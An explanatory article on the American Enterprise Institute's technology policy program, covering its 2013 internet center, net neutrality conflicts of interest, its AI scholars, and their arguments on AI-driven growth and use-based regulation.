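# The American Enterprise Institute's technology policy program and its scholars' work on AI

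## How AEI built its technology program

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is a conservative think tank in Washington, D.C. A group of New York businessmen led by Lewis H. Brown founded it in 1938 as the American Enterprise Association. It took its present name in 1962 to avoid being mistaken for a trade association that lobbies for its members. AEI advocates private enterprise and limited government. Economics was its first subject and remains its core. It also studies foreign and defense policy, health care, education and law. Robert Doar, who once ran New York City's welfare programs, has been its president since July 2019.

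AEI's work on artificial intelligence (AI) grew out of an older program on telephone and internet regulation. Since 2024 its Center for Technology, Science, and Energy (CTSE) has been the main home for that work, though economists and other scholars elsewhere in the institute also write about AI. Most of the AEI scholars who write about AI share a market-oriented outlook, but they disagree, sometimes sharply, about China, catastrophic risk and what AI means for human life.

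### Money and the neutrality rule

AEI took in $75.4 million in 2025 and spent $73.5 million. The money comes from individuals, foundations and corporations, and AEI accepts none from U.S. or foreign governments, according to its *Support AEI* page. Donors who give $25,000 a year can join AEI's National Council, which gives them access to private gatherings.

On the same page, AEI commits to taking no institutional positions, so an AI paper published under the institute's name represents only its author's opinion. Keller (2023), AEI's spokesperson, defended the rule after an essayist alleged that the institute had called an all-staff meeting to discuss whether it was still conservative. Keller called the story false and wrote that scholars have "the academic freedom to disagree with management and each other." Tax law gives AEI another reason to separate itself from its scholars' views. As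 a tax-exempt educational body, it generally may not try to influence legislation, but its scholars "frequently do take positions on policy and other issues," according to AEI wording quoted in DeSmog's *American Enterprise Institute (AEI)*, a profile on a site critical of the institute.

Scholars have this freedom within a set of shared beliefs. AEI describes their ideas as "rooted in our belief in democracy, free enterprise, American strength and global leadership" in its Devex directory entry, *American Enterprise Institute (AEI)*. Someone who rejected free enterprise would be an unusual hire. The scholars' opinions do vary, but probably less than those at a large university.

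AEI's resident fellows work there as their main job, while nonresident fellows write under its name but have their main job elsewhere, often at a university or a consulting firm. In the 2010s AEI gave several such people the title of visiting scholar or visiting fellow. The distinction matters more in the technology program than in most of AEI's fields because the program has relied on people with other employers from the start.

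### The 2013 internet center

Technology was a side subject at AEI until September 2013, when the institute opened its Center for Internet, Communications, and Technology Policy. Its first director was Jeffrey Eisenach, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission and the White House budget office. He had been a visiting scholar at AEI since 2012, according to Ballotpedia's *Jeff Eisenach*. James Glassman, co-author of the stock market book *Dow 36,000*, joined as a visiting fellow, and the center published commentary on a new blog, TechPolicyDaily.

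Eggerton reported at the time, in *AEI Launches Internet Free Market Center*, that the center aimed to push for a hands-off approach to the internet. It launched a week after a federal appeals court heard Verizon's challenge to the Open Internet order of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, cable and broadcasting companies. The order was an early version of net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking websites or discriminating among them.

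Eisenach explained his reasoning to a Washington Post reporter, Lee, in *Why Verizon and AT&T are more innovative than 'the left' thinks*. He feared that the FCC would gradually move from regulating wires to regulating everything that ran over them, until the country had "a Federal Computer Commission." He wanted antitrust enforcement after a firm had abused its position instead of rules that bound every firm beforehand. His argument came from public choice economics, the study of how interest groups use government. Once an agency can order a dominant firm to share its network or its software, he said, "the line forms at the door of all the rent-seekers," meaning companies that want access at a special price. The firm that built the network then keeps less of the return, and firms in general invest less.

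Eisenach was not an absolutist. He had sided with the plaintiffs in the Microsoft antitrust case, he agreed with Lee that the patent system was broken, and he worried about the government's growing ability to store and analyze personal data. Lee challenged him by pointing out that Comcast sells video in competition with Netflix, so an internet provider can have a motive to hurt a website. Lee also noted that the FCC had itself protected young online services from the regional telephone companies in the 1980s and 1990s. Eisenach replied that those companies had been monopolies and that customers now had plenty of choice. He also cited FCC data showing that speeds on DSL, internet service over telephone lines, were rising 38 percent a year. That figure is good evidence of investment, but it has less bearing on whether a provider with a video business would treat Netflix fairly.

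In much of their current writing about AI, AEI scholars favor acting on harm after it occurs over setting rules in advance.

### Net neutrality and the Verizon money

After Verizon won its case, the FCC under chairman Tom Wheeler adopted stronger rules in February 2015. Eisenach was among their most active opponents. He testified in the Senate, filed comments with the FCC and met with its lawyers. He was also a paid consultant to Verizon and its trade association. Lipton, Confessore and Williams (2016) reported this in *Think Tank Scholar or Corporate Consultant?*, a New York Times article based on an examination of 75 think tanks.

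According to that account, Eisenach's two jobs overlapped. A few months after taking over the 2013 internet center, he became a senior vice president at NERA, an economic consulting firm. At least a dozen times between 2007 and 2016, he published studies that Verizon or a group it supported had paid for, and AEI later released one of them under its own name. The reporters obtained dozens of his emails with the FCC, and he had sent all but one from his AEI address. In them he asked for meetings with commissioners on AEI's behalf and told the Republican members what the FCC's general counsel had said to him about Wheeler's thinking. He also invited one of those members to use an AEI event to "lay out the case against" the rules.

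Eisenach did disclose some of this. His AEI biography mentioned NERA, and a study named the company that had commissioned it. But the public could not see his full list of clients, and he gave no such list when he testified. At a Senate hearing in September 2014, he said he was there as an AEI visiting scholar and that the views were his own. AEI's spokeswoman, Judy Mayka Stecker, told Lipton and colleagues that she saw no conflict. She said scholars had to file an annual report on outside activities and that AEI had "not as an institution sought to influence or constrain" that work.

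Other think tanks responded differently to the same problem. The Peterson Institute for International Economics barred its scholars from outside jobs in the field they wrote about and let three people go. Brookings told its unpaid nonresident scholars to testify before Congress under the title of their paying job. *Think tank scholar or corporate consultant* (2016), the Anchorage Daily News' shorter printing of the Times story, reports both changes. Under the Brookings rule, Eisenach would have testified before the Senate as a NERA executive.

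Eisenach also wrote two papers for Facebook, which supported net neutrality, yet he continued to oppose it, so it would be too simple to conclude that Verizon bought the argument. Other AEI scholars made a similar case. *Beyond Net Neutrality* (Jamison and Layton, 2016) argued that the American rules were backfiring, and proposed acting quickly against monopoly power when it appeared while leaving new services free to develop. It conceded that a monopoly using its power would drain value from the economy and allow only the innovations that suited it.

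After the 2016 election, three of these critics from AEI's small center became advisers on the FCC's future. In November, President-elect Donald Trump named Eisenach and Mark Jamison, a University of Florida economist who had worked on the lobbying team of the telephone company Sprint in the 1990s, to his FCC transition team (Pressman, 2016, *Trump Picks Staunch Opponents of Net Neutrality to Oversee FCC*). Roslyn Layton, a visiting fellow at the 2013 internet center, joined them days later. The FCC repealed the net neutrality rules in December 2017, though the transition team's influence on the repeal is hard to separate from that of the Republican majority that any Republican president would have appointed.

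The center then faded, with no public ending that can be dated. Eisenach was still its director in December 2016, according to *Roslyn Layton Added to Trump FCC Team* (2016). The Benton Institute's *American Enterprise Institute* archive lists pieces AEI published in April 2018 by Jamison, Layton and Bronwyn Howell, on subjects such as Facebook and the merger of AT&T with Time Warner. The last dated mention of the center is in a 2019 conference biography, the Internet Governance Forum's *Shane Tews*, which describes Tews as managing its program on internet governance and cybersecurity. By April 2025 the American Enterprise Institute website listed CTSE among its centers but no longer listed the 2013 internet center.

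Eisenach's own departure is just as hard to date. NERA's *Jeffrey A Eisenach*, an undated biography from his consulting firm, lists him as a current AEI visiting scholar, but *Jeffrey Eisenach*, an undated page from the technology policy think tank ITIF, lists AEI among his previous affiliations. He has no visible role in AEI's current work on AI.

### Doar's presidency and the founding of CTSE

Doar's field is antipoverty policy, and the technology program changed under him mainly through the people who joined it. Tews provided continuity. She began her career in the George H. W. Bush White House and later ran global policy at Verisign, the company that maintains the master directory of .com addresses. She hosts AEI's podcast "Explain to Shane," which began with internet policy and expanded to generative AI. In some episodes, she and Brent Orrell, an AEI senior fellow, discuss which skills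 employers will want as language models spread.

Klon Kitchen joined AEI in 2021 from the Heritage Foundation, another conservative think tank, where he had directed the Center for Technology Policy. Before that he had been national security adviser to Senator Ben Sasse. At AEI he studied the use of new technology in intelligence and war, including AI, robotics and quantum science, according to George Mason University's *Klon Kitchen*. This widened the program, since the 2013 internet center had dealt mostly with markets. Kitchen later moved to Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington firm that advises companies on national security.

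Will Rinehart had joined AEI by July 2024 from the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. He studies how politics and economic interests shape the rules for technology. He had worked in the same small circle as his colleagues. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *William Rinehart*, he had been at the Progress & Freedom Foundation, where Eisenach was once president, and at TechFreedom, whose board Tews chairs. These shared ties, rather than instruction from above, probably explain part of the similarity in outlook among AEI's technology scholars.

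AEI founded CTSE in 2024 under M. Anthony Mills, who has a doctorate in philosophy from Notre Dame and studies how expert knowledge fits into democratic government. He came from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank where he had launched a science policy program, according to the Hertog Foundation. He also teaches at Notre Dame, according to his Commonweal author page.

The American Enterprise Institute's *About Us* statement for the center clearly reflects Mills's interests. It criticizes political debate for lacking informed analysis of technology's place in public life, then warns of "illiberal forces" on the left and right and of institutions "tempted by technocracy," or rule by experts. CTSE describes itself as "a humane alternative in science and technology policy" that serves human freedom and dignity. It promises to take worries about government oversight and new technology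 seriously "without falling into populism and doomerism," the latter being the belief that technology is leading to catastrophe. Its stated aims are first-rate science, new technology and plentiful energy in the service of a free, secure and prosperous United States.

The tone changed greatly from the 2013 launch. Eisenach named "the left" as his opponent and regulation as the danger, while CTSE has opponents on both sides and uses a language of dignity that its predecessor did not. The subjects changed less than the statement suggests, because the center added AI to the older agenda without replacing it. One of its first events, on February 21, 2024, dealt with research on dangerous pathogens, but the American Enterprise Institute's page of early CTSE work also has pieces against an electric vehicle rule and the federal antitrust suit against Apple, and an April 2024 conversation about cryptocurrency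 between AEI's Jim Harper and the venture capitalist Chris Dixon. Two years later, the center's page on the AEI website still carried articles on speech law and an event marking thirty years of the Telecommunications Act.

By December 2025 the center had 17 scholars and three research assistants, according to AEI's job advertisement *Program Manager, Center for Technology, Science, and Energy* (2025). The program manager edits daily articles for the technology channel of AEI's blog, AEIdeas. The channel now does what TechPolicyDaily was set up to do. A daily newsletter, Tech Policy Outlook, promotes the articles, and a monthly one, the Nexus, covers the center as a whole. The manager also helps scholars prepare testimony and reports weekly to the director on their dealings with Congress. Much of AEI's output on AI is therefore short commentary, timed to the news. The center also has slower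 projects, including the Council on AI Ethics, a group of 19 scholars and practitioners.

### Who writes on AI, as of December 2026

Two of the people who matter most for the AI debate work mainly outside technology policy. Michael Strain, a labor economist, directs AEI's economic policy studies and teaches at Georgetown University, according to the Economic Strategy Group's *Michael R. Strain*. John Bailey, a former White House domestic policy adviser who writes on AI in education, is a nonresident senior fellow, according to *John Bailey*, a speaker page from the ASU+GSV Summit, an education technology conference. Jamison was no longer on AEI's list of scholars by December 2016, but he is now a nonresident senior fellow and runs the University of Florida's Public Utility Research Center, according to RealClearMarkets' *Mark Jamison*. Firm, dated evidence supports Rinehart's title of senior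 fellow, in PYMNTS's *Written By Will Rinehart*, and Tews's title, in Lawfare's *Shane Tews*. Several other titles come from undated biographies and may be out of date.

| Scholar | Role at AEI | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Pethokoukis | Senior fellow | Economic growth and technology | Unconfirmed for December 2026 |
| Will Rinehart | Senior fellow | Political economy of technology, AI regulation | In post in January 2026 (PYMNTS) |
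| Shane Tews | Nonresident senior fellow | Cybersecurity, internet governance, AI | In post in August 2026 (Lawfare) |
| Klon Kitchen | Senior fellow from 2021 | National security and technology | Moved to Beacon; any remaining AEI title unconfirmed |
| John Bailey | Nonresident senior fellow | AI in education | Undated listing (ASU+GSV Summit) |
| Michael Strain | Director of economic policy studies | Labor markets, the wider economy | In post in 2026 |
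| Brent Orrell | Senior fellow | Work and skills | Undated listing (Podchaser) |
| Bronwyn Howell | Nonresident senior fellow | Telecommunications and technology regulation | Writing for AEI by April 2018; present title unconfirmed |
| Mark Jamison | Nonresident senior fellow | Technology and the economy, the FCC | Undated listing (RealClearMarkets) |
| Jim Harper | Nonresident senior fellow | Privacy, cryptocurrency | At AEI in April 2024; present title unconfirmed |
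| Ryan Fedasiuk | Fellow | China and technology | Unconfirmed for December 2026 |

### Outside jobs and donors

AEI still relies on people who also advise companies, which raises the same question as Eisenach's work for Verizon. Tews is president of Logan Circle Strategies, an advisory firm. Her 2019 biography for the Internet Governance Forum said the firm worked with clients on communications technology policy and cybersecurity, much the same subjects she covers at AEI. Before that she consulted for Vrge Strategies, which advises technology companies on internet policy, according to ITIF's *Shane Tews*. She also sits on the board of SeedAI, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, according to Constituting America's *Shane Tews*. Kitchen has advised technology companies. According to his conference biography, the organizations Bailey advises include the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy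 of Meta's founder and his wife, and Trustible.ai, which sells software for managing AI risks and complying with AI rules.

These interests differ. A company that builds AI models will usually want fewer rules, while a company like Trustible can gain customers when governments write more of them. A scholar's outside job is public. Tews's firm, for example, appears in almost every biography of her. But as Lipton and colleagues also found in 2016, a reader can learn that a scholar has clients and usually cannot learn who they are or whether they have a stake in the bill the scholar is writing about.

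AEI's answer rests on academic freedom. Stecker said in 2016 that AEI believed in "the open competition of ideas" and encouraged its scholars to engage with experts from all sectors, and Keller's 2023 statement of the neutrality rule is similar in spirit. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that donors dictate conclusions through management, and the open disagreements among AEI scholars support it. It does not address the narrower worry about consultants, because a rule that protects scholars from interference by AEI does not change their relations with paying clients. The annual report on outside activities could help, but it goes to AEI rather than to readers.

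AEI discloses the categories of its donors and says it refuses government money. But "corporations" is a broad category, and AEI does not say in its description whether it includes companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, or how much any such companies give.

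## AI as a source of growth: productivity, jobs and schools

James Pethokoukis, a senior fellow, makes AEI's economic case for AI in posts and newsletters several times a month. He is a conservative who wants technology to advance faster, which is the theme of his 2023 book, *The Conservative Futurist*. He greets readers of his newsletter, Faster, Please!, as "Up Wingers," meaning people who favor growth, progress and abundance. He thinks AI has not done much for the economy yet but probably will, and that the wait is normal.

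### The argument from past progress

Pethokoukis's *AI: An Engine of Human Progress*, his side of a 2025 debate in The Dispatch, begins with earlier inventions. Steam, electricity, antibiotics and computers all unsettled people, but each made them richer or helped them live longer. He sees little reason to think AI will be "different in kind anytime soon."

Long-run forecasts put U.S. growth near 1.8 percent a year. In his main estimate, AI could add a modest 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points if businesses adopt it widely, train people to use it and build new products around it. Such gains compound, and he cites an analysis in which an extra half point of productivity growth would cut the projected ratio of federal debt to GDP by about 40 percent by midcentury. He also mentions a high-adoption scenario with growth near 3 percent, which would require an increase more than twice the top of his main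 range. AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), a post on AEIdeas, gives a similar figure: "three percent GDP growth, not 30 percent growth." It relies on forecasts that mostly treat AI like the steam engine or the internet.

Pethokoukis defends growth as more than a way to buy more things. He notes that across 134 countries, GDP per person correlates very closely with a broader measure of welfare that includes life expectancy, leisure and inequality. He also cites an estimate that the world economy would have to grow fivefold to bring global poverty down to Denmark's level. The cross-country comparison is weaker evidence about who gains within one country, especially if the profits from AI go mainly to the owners of the technology.

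The historical record is also a problem for Pethokoukis. U.S. income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI* (2026). Electric light, the combustion engine, transistors and the internet all arrived in that period. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies because many industries can use them, and they raise productivity after those industries reorganize. On this record, they kept growth going without raising its long-run rate. AI could matter as much as electricity and still only replace the growth that older technologies no longer supply. Pethokoukis's half point is compatible with this record, but 3 percent is harder to defend.

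He considered a larger change in *Is Transformative Artificial Intelligence Just Around the Corner?* (2025), a March essay for AEI's magazine, The American Enterprise. In the text reposted in Climateer Investing's *AI* (2025), he argued that people will know transformative AI "by its socioeconomic fruits," not by its test scores. He borrowed an early-warning sign from the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, a rise in long-term, inflation-adjusted interest rates. Investors who expect AI either to make everyone much richer or to kill everyone have less reason to save for the future, so lenders would demand more interest. At the time he thought bond markets and economic data offered "a useful corrective to breathless predictions."

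By July 2026, Pethokoukis (2026) had named the two camps in *How fast is transformative AI approaching?* Members of the San Francisco Consensus expect superintelligence fairly soon. The Acela Corridor Consensus, named after the train between Washington and Boston, consists mostly of economists at banks, government bodies and think tanks, who consider AI an important general-purpose technology but see no strong evidence of a break in history. Pethokoukis places himself in the Acela camp and says he keeps looking for evidence that it is too cautious, as a check on his own bias.

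### Why the gains can take years

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think AI has the three marks of a general-purpose technology: it spreads widely, it leads to many related inventions, and its core technology keeps improving. Such a technology can still spread for years before productivity, or output per hour of work, changes much.

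The delay begins inside each business, which usually adds a new tool to its existing work. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one electric motor but left every machine in place gained little. Ozkan, an economist at the St. Louis Fed, told Fortune (2026) that it took "several decades" to reorganize factories, retrain workers and change workflows around electricity. Meanwhile, employees spend paid hours learning tools and rewriting procedures, and little of the result counts as output. National figures change only after the businesses that reorganize well grow or their competitors copy them. Computers took about as long. Businesses had them from the 1960s, but the productivity boom came in the 1990s, as Pethokoukis recalled in an interview with City Journal.

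A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in all. Forty of them use AI for tasks that used to take each of them two hours a week, and AI cuts that time by a quarter. The firm saves 20 hours a week, or 0.5 percent of its total hours. If it also spends 20 hours a week on training and new procedures, its measured productivity does not change.

Ten years later, 80 employees use the same AI for tasks that used to take each of them eight hours a week, and the training is over. The firm now saves 160 hours a week, or 4 percent, and produces about 4.2 percent more per hour. Spread over the decade, that is 0.4 points a year, the middle of Pethokoukis's range. The AI in this example never improves, so all of the gain comes from more people using it for more of their work.

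According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, economists want to know how many people use AI, how intensively they use it, and how much it improves each task. The total gain is roughly the product of the three, so it stays small if any one of them is low. AEI's Will Rinehart told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that gains on single tasks do not automatically raise productivity or wages, partly because quality can fall when people rely on AI for tasks it does badly (Rinehart 2026).

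### The Federal Reserve paper and the adoption figures

In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying* (November 16, 2026), Pethokoukis discussed a Fed paper on AI's part in the recent rise in U.S. productivity growth. He was not surprised by its conclusion that AI "isn't yet playing much of a role, if any." His description fits the paper Carollo and colleagues published that month.

Carollo and colleagues reviewed existing evidence on data center investment, AI adoption, prices, jobs and productivity, and finished most of the analysis in June 2026. They attribute the recent rise in U.S. productivity growth mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They judge AI's effect on productivity to be small so far but expect it to become large and lasting.

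AI's clearest effect on the economy so far is investment. Plans for new data centers passed $1 trillion in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024, according to a Chinese news report on a Federal Reserve paper, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). About half of such spending goes to imports, which do not add to U.S. output.

Data on individual industries are more mixed. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries account for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but adoption explained little of the national change. By contrast, the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. This fits Pethokoukis's expectation that the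 first gains will come in fields rich in data and language, such as software. But the sector also sells AI, so strong demand for its products could explain part of the rise. Immigration policy may also have contributed to the national increase. The Economist notes that tighter rules removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low, which raises the average without making anyone more productive.

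Pethokoukis expects businesses to be "eager to tell us" when AI pays off. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies already mention AI increasingly often when they discuss productivity with investors, although the effects are not clear in national data. Much of what they describe has yet to happen, Fortune reported. Executives have reason to make such statements to shareholders whether or not the gains arrive, so the productivity data are better evidence.

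The Census Bureau survey that Carollo and colleagues used put the share of firms using AI at about 20 percent. According to 金融界, other studies put it at 58 to 78 percent because they word the question and weight firms differently. The article also cites surveys up to early 2026 in which more than 40 percent of workers used AI at work, but only about 10 percent used it daily. Firms that have adopted AI mostly use it in a few functions, such as IT, marketing and finance. This pattern, in which many people have tried AI but few use it intensively, resembles the first stage of the worked example.

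Pethokoukis draws the same lesson in his posts from the fall of 2026. "Patience continues to be required," he wrote on September 30 in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Real-World Frictions* (2026). Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said in its filing to sell shares to the public that businesses were in the "early phases" of using AI. *Anthropic's S-1 Shows an AI Revolution Still Getting Started* (Pethokoukis, 2026) stressed the word "early." In November, *Business Is Still Trying to Figure Out AI* (Pethokoukis, 2026) called AI a powerful general-purpose technology that firms had yet to make productive.

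Pethokoukis's message has changed little since July 2025. In a post that month, which Climateer Investing's *Pethokoukis* (2025) copied, he reported that JPMorgan strategists had found no AI gains in the statistics and believed they "largely lie ahead of us." That may be right, but it is hard to test without a deadline, because a year without gains fits it as well as a year with them.

AEI's *Do We Need a Reboot?* (2023) cited a McKinsey estimate that AI could add $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy, and argued that almost all of the long-term benefit depends on adopting it early.

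### Jobs, skills and schools

Michael Strain, AEI's director of economic policy studies, served on the National Academies committee that published a report on AI and work in late 2024. The report explored what policymakers must do to make AI change the workforce for the better, according to AEI's weekly digest. The digest described both a chance of faster productivity growth and a risk of economic dislocation. The report came out before most of the evidence that economists now debate.

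Carollo and colleagues cite a study of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. 金融界 reports that their employment fell 16 percent relative to older workers in the same occupations and to workers in less exposed ones. Employers mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissing existing staff. Beginners may be more at risk because they do simpler, more standardized tasks, while experienced workers know their firm in ways that AI does not. For the workforce as a whole, Carollo and colleagues describe the effects as small and mixed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. The finding on young workers is a serious warning, but it covers a limited share of U.S. jobs.

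Rinehart told the senators that the workers AI is most likely to replace are not the ones it helps most. If so, average wages could rise while some workers lose, and training would matter more than one would expect from the total number of jobs. Brent Orrell also discusses skills in his podcast conversations with Shane Tews. In a New York Fed survey, more firms reported retraining workers than laying them off. Pethokoukis wrote in his March 2025 essay that government could strengthen welfare programs, make the transition easier for displaced workers and redesign education around "uniquely human skills."

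John Bailey covers schools for AEI. Schools train future workers but are likely to adopt AI slowly. Pethokoukis expects education to adopt it in a later wave, along with manufacturing, logistics and health care. The 2025 AEIdeas post quotes Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who thought that even if AI stopped improving that spring, fields including education, medicine and law would see a decade of major changes. Any gains from better teaching would take even longer to show up in productivity statistics, because students raise output only after they start work.

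### If AI can do most cognitive work

The strongest objection to comparing AI with electricity is that AI capable of most cognitive work would remove a limit that earlier technologies left in place. Machines took over physical labor and calculation, but people still did most of the thinking, so the number of human researchers limited the supply of new ideas.

Pethokoukis raises the objection himself, citing a 2021 analysis by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. If machines can fully replace scientists, their ideas bring growth and better machines, which produce still more ideas. Davidson argued that this loop could raise growth from 2 or 3 percent a year to double digits. Better AI might also shorten the slow stages of adoption. In *AI at the Ground-Level for Business*, Pethokoukis (2026) expects new firms to build AI in from the start and adoption to get easier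 as the technology improves.

The idea that AI could raise growth also has support outside AEI. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy, reports that Anthropic's growth scenarios range from 2.4 percent a year, through 5.4 percent, to an "extreme" 15.4 percent with 12 percent unemployment. Federal Reserve Chairman Kevin Warsh said in November that AI could "supercharge idea generation," according to Rugaber's *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026). Carollo and colleagues think AI tools already speed up research, and cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow.

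Pethokoukis cites two economists in reply. Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University says that growth of 30 percent a year for 25 years would require AI to improve human welfare a thousandfold, more than all past inventions combined. Compounding gives a factor of about 700, which barely affects his argument. Dietrich Vollrath adds that people whose incomes rose so fast might work less, which would slow measured growth. Pethokoukis also expects bottlenecks, regulation and political backlash.

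These replies are more convincing against 30 percent growth than against 5 or 10 percent. Vollrath's point depends on human labor still limiting output. If AI did most of the work, people could take more time off without slowing the economy much. Bottlenecks are a stronger reply, and AI companies already face them. Delivery times for some of the gas turbines that power data centers have risen from two years to more than five, according to 金融界.

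Moll and Imas, who are not AEI scholars, accept in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline. They therefore reject Davidson's numbers without accepting Pethokoukis's much lower ones.

*Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis 2026) cites a spring 2026 survey of economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. In every group, roughly four in five expected life at the end of 2030 to resemble life in 2026. The survey measures only expectations, and Pethokoukis allows that AI could surprise the respondents.

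### Data that would tell the two apart

Both views allow for a slow start, so today's small productivity effect doesn't show which is right. The breadth and speed of a later rise would be better evidence. If AI resembles computers or electricity, gains should spread gradually from software and finance to factories, hospitals and schools. If it replaces most cognitive work, it should raise productivity in many industries within a few years. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that U.S. output grew about 5 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, against a norm of 3 percent, and that productivity rose with it. It finds no such pattern in current data.

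Unemployment is a poor test of the objection. Economists expect it to differ little over five years whether AI progress is slow or rapid, according to Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*. Low unemployment would therefore not refute the objection, though a jump to 12 percent, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, would support it. Labor's share of national income should respond sooner, because AI that replaces workers moves income from wages to the owners of computers and software. The same economists expect that share to fall several points further by 2030 if progress is rapid.

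Interest rates, the sign Pethokoukis chose in 2025, have become harder to interpret. Borrowing to build data centers and the Federal Reserve's efforts to fight inflation can both push them up, even if no investor expects AI to transform the world.

The most direct evidence would come from research and development, which Davidson's loop depends on and where firms still use AI relatively little. The comparison with electricity will have failed if firms begin to use AI heavily there, and new drugs, materials and machines then reach the market much faster while growth climbs past 5 percent. Pethokoukis will have been right to ask for patience if AI keeps solving famous problems but growth stays between 2 and 3 percent.

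## Regulate uses of AI before models: the market-oriented case

James Pethokoukis expects AI to pay off only after years of adoption. If he is right, rules that slow adoption also postpone the gains. Several AEI scholars therefore want government to start with the laws and agencies that already cover hospitals, banks and employers, an approach known as sector regulation. They are more skeptical of special rules for frontier models.

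### The argument and its premises

Pethokoukis and Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI*, the transcript of a podcast interview, explained much of the reasoning. Bronwyn Howell studies regulation at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. Her answers and Will Rinehart's work on California legislation supply five premises:

1. Nobody knows in advance which harms a general AI model will cause, so early rules will often guard against the wrong dangers and block useful inventions. Howell argued this in the interview.
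2. Existing law already applies to AI and can deal with harm after it occurs. Pethokoukis listed consumer protection, product recalls, negligence, design defects and property law, and Howell agreed.
3. The risk of an AI system depends on its use. A restaurant's scheduling program and a bank's loan screening need different safeguards, as Rinehart (2025) argued in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*.
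4. Compliance costs money, and large firms can bear the cost more easily. Howell feared that only the richest developers would be able to stay in the field.
5. Delay has victims too. In Rinehart's example, a community bank gives up automated credit scoring to avoid the cost of compliance, and fewer people get loans.

If all five hold, government should rely first on the law of the field where people use AI, and write rules for models only where that law fails.

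Howell argues against the precautionary principle, under which a new technology may enter the market only if its makers can show that any harm will stay below a set level. She thinks this works for medicines, because the people at risk are the people who take them and years of testing have shown what a safe dose is, but neither is true of AI. As an example of a rule aimed at the wrong danger, she cites the requirement that a man with a flag walk in front of early cars. Lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, though cars were easier to control. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag and were unprepared for fast cars once it was gone.

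But if Howell is right that nobody knows what a model can do, lawsuits may not be enough to repair the damage. After-the-fact law works when a victim can identify who caused the harm and that party can pay for it. Howell saw part of this problem when she wondered whether European rules that favor big developers amount to an insurance fund, since those firms could pay if something went wrong.

She also cited a Stanford count of 123 incidents of AI causing harm in 2023, a tiny number compared with how often AI was used. The count is fair evidence about everyday chatbots but weak evidence about rare, severe accidents, and it predates companies' use of large teams of AI agents.

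Critics outside AEI doubt that existing law is adequate. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare it to software that programmers keep patching but never rebuild. They argue that Congress never dealt with the markets for data, cloud computing, search and app stores on which AI now depends, so each new use of an old statute makes the problem worse. They want a new expert agency. Their objection is stronger for harms that are hard to trace. Courts have long applied negligence law to new products, and a patient injured by a faulty device knows whom to sue, but a person whose data passed through several brokers into a training set may not.

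### Howell on the industries that use AI

Howell returned to the subject in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (December 4, 2026). She argued that AI applications have already spread widely and brought vulnerabilities along with opportunities, so managing the risks in every industry that uses AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models. She wrote that the developers of those models can't and shouldn't be expected to manage all these risks alone.

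She may be right. Suppose a model drafts a hospital's discharge instructions correctly 99 times in 100, and the hospital stops having nurses check them. No test of the model before its release would reveal that decision, and the developer can't see it, but a health regulator could. Howell had made a related point in 2024 about open-source models, whose developers do not control what others build with them.

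But "as important" is a weaker claim than "first," so someone could accept Howell's whole argument and still want Congress to regulate frontier developers this year.

### What AI laws cost

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) tried to estimate the cost of regulation, starting with official estimates for two California privacy rules and a proposed federal rule. One California rule requires companies to assess the risks of processing personal data. The other requires them to tell people when software makes important decisions about them, such as on loans or jobs, and to let them opt out. The federal rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would have required developers of advanced models to report to the government every quarter.

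He distrusted the official figures, with some reason. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office found one federal paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. So he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate the hours of work.

| Rule | Official first-year hours per firm | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
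|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| BIS reporting | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concluded that the models "consistently" predicted much higher costs than the government, but several of ChatGPT's first-year figures are lower than the official ones. The gap is clearer in later years, when California's economists expected the risk assessments to take 18 to 36 hours a year, while ChatGPT estimated 40 to 150 and the other two models 150 to 240. None of these numbers comes from a company that has done the work. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and uses the models as a rough check.

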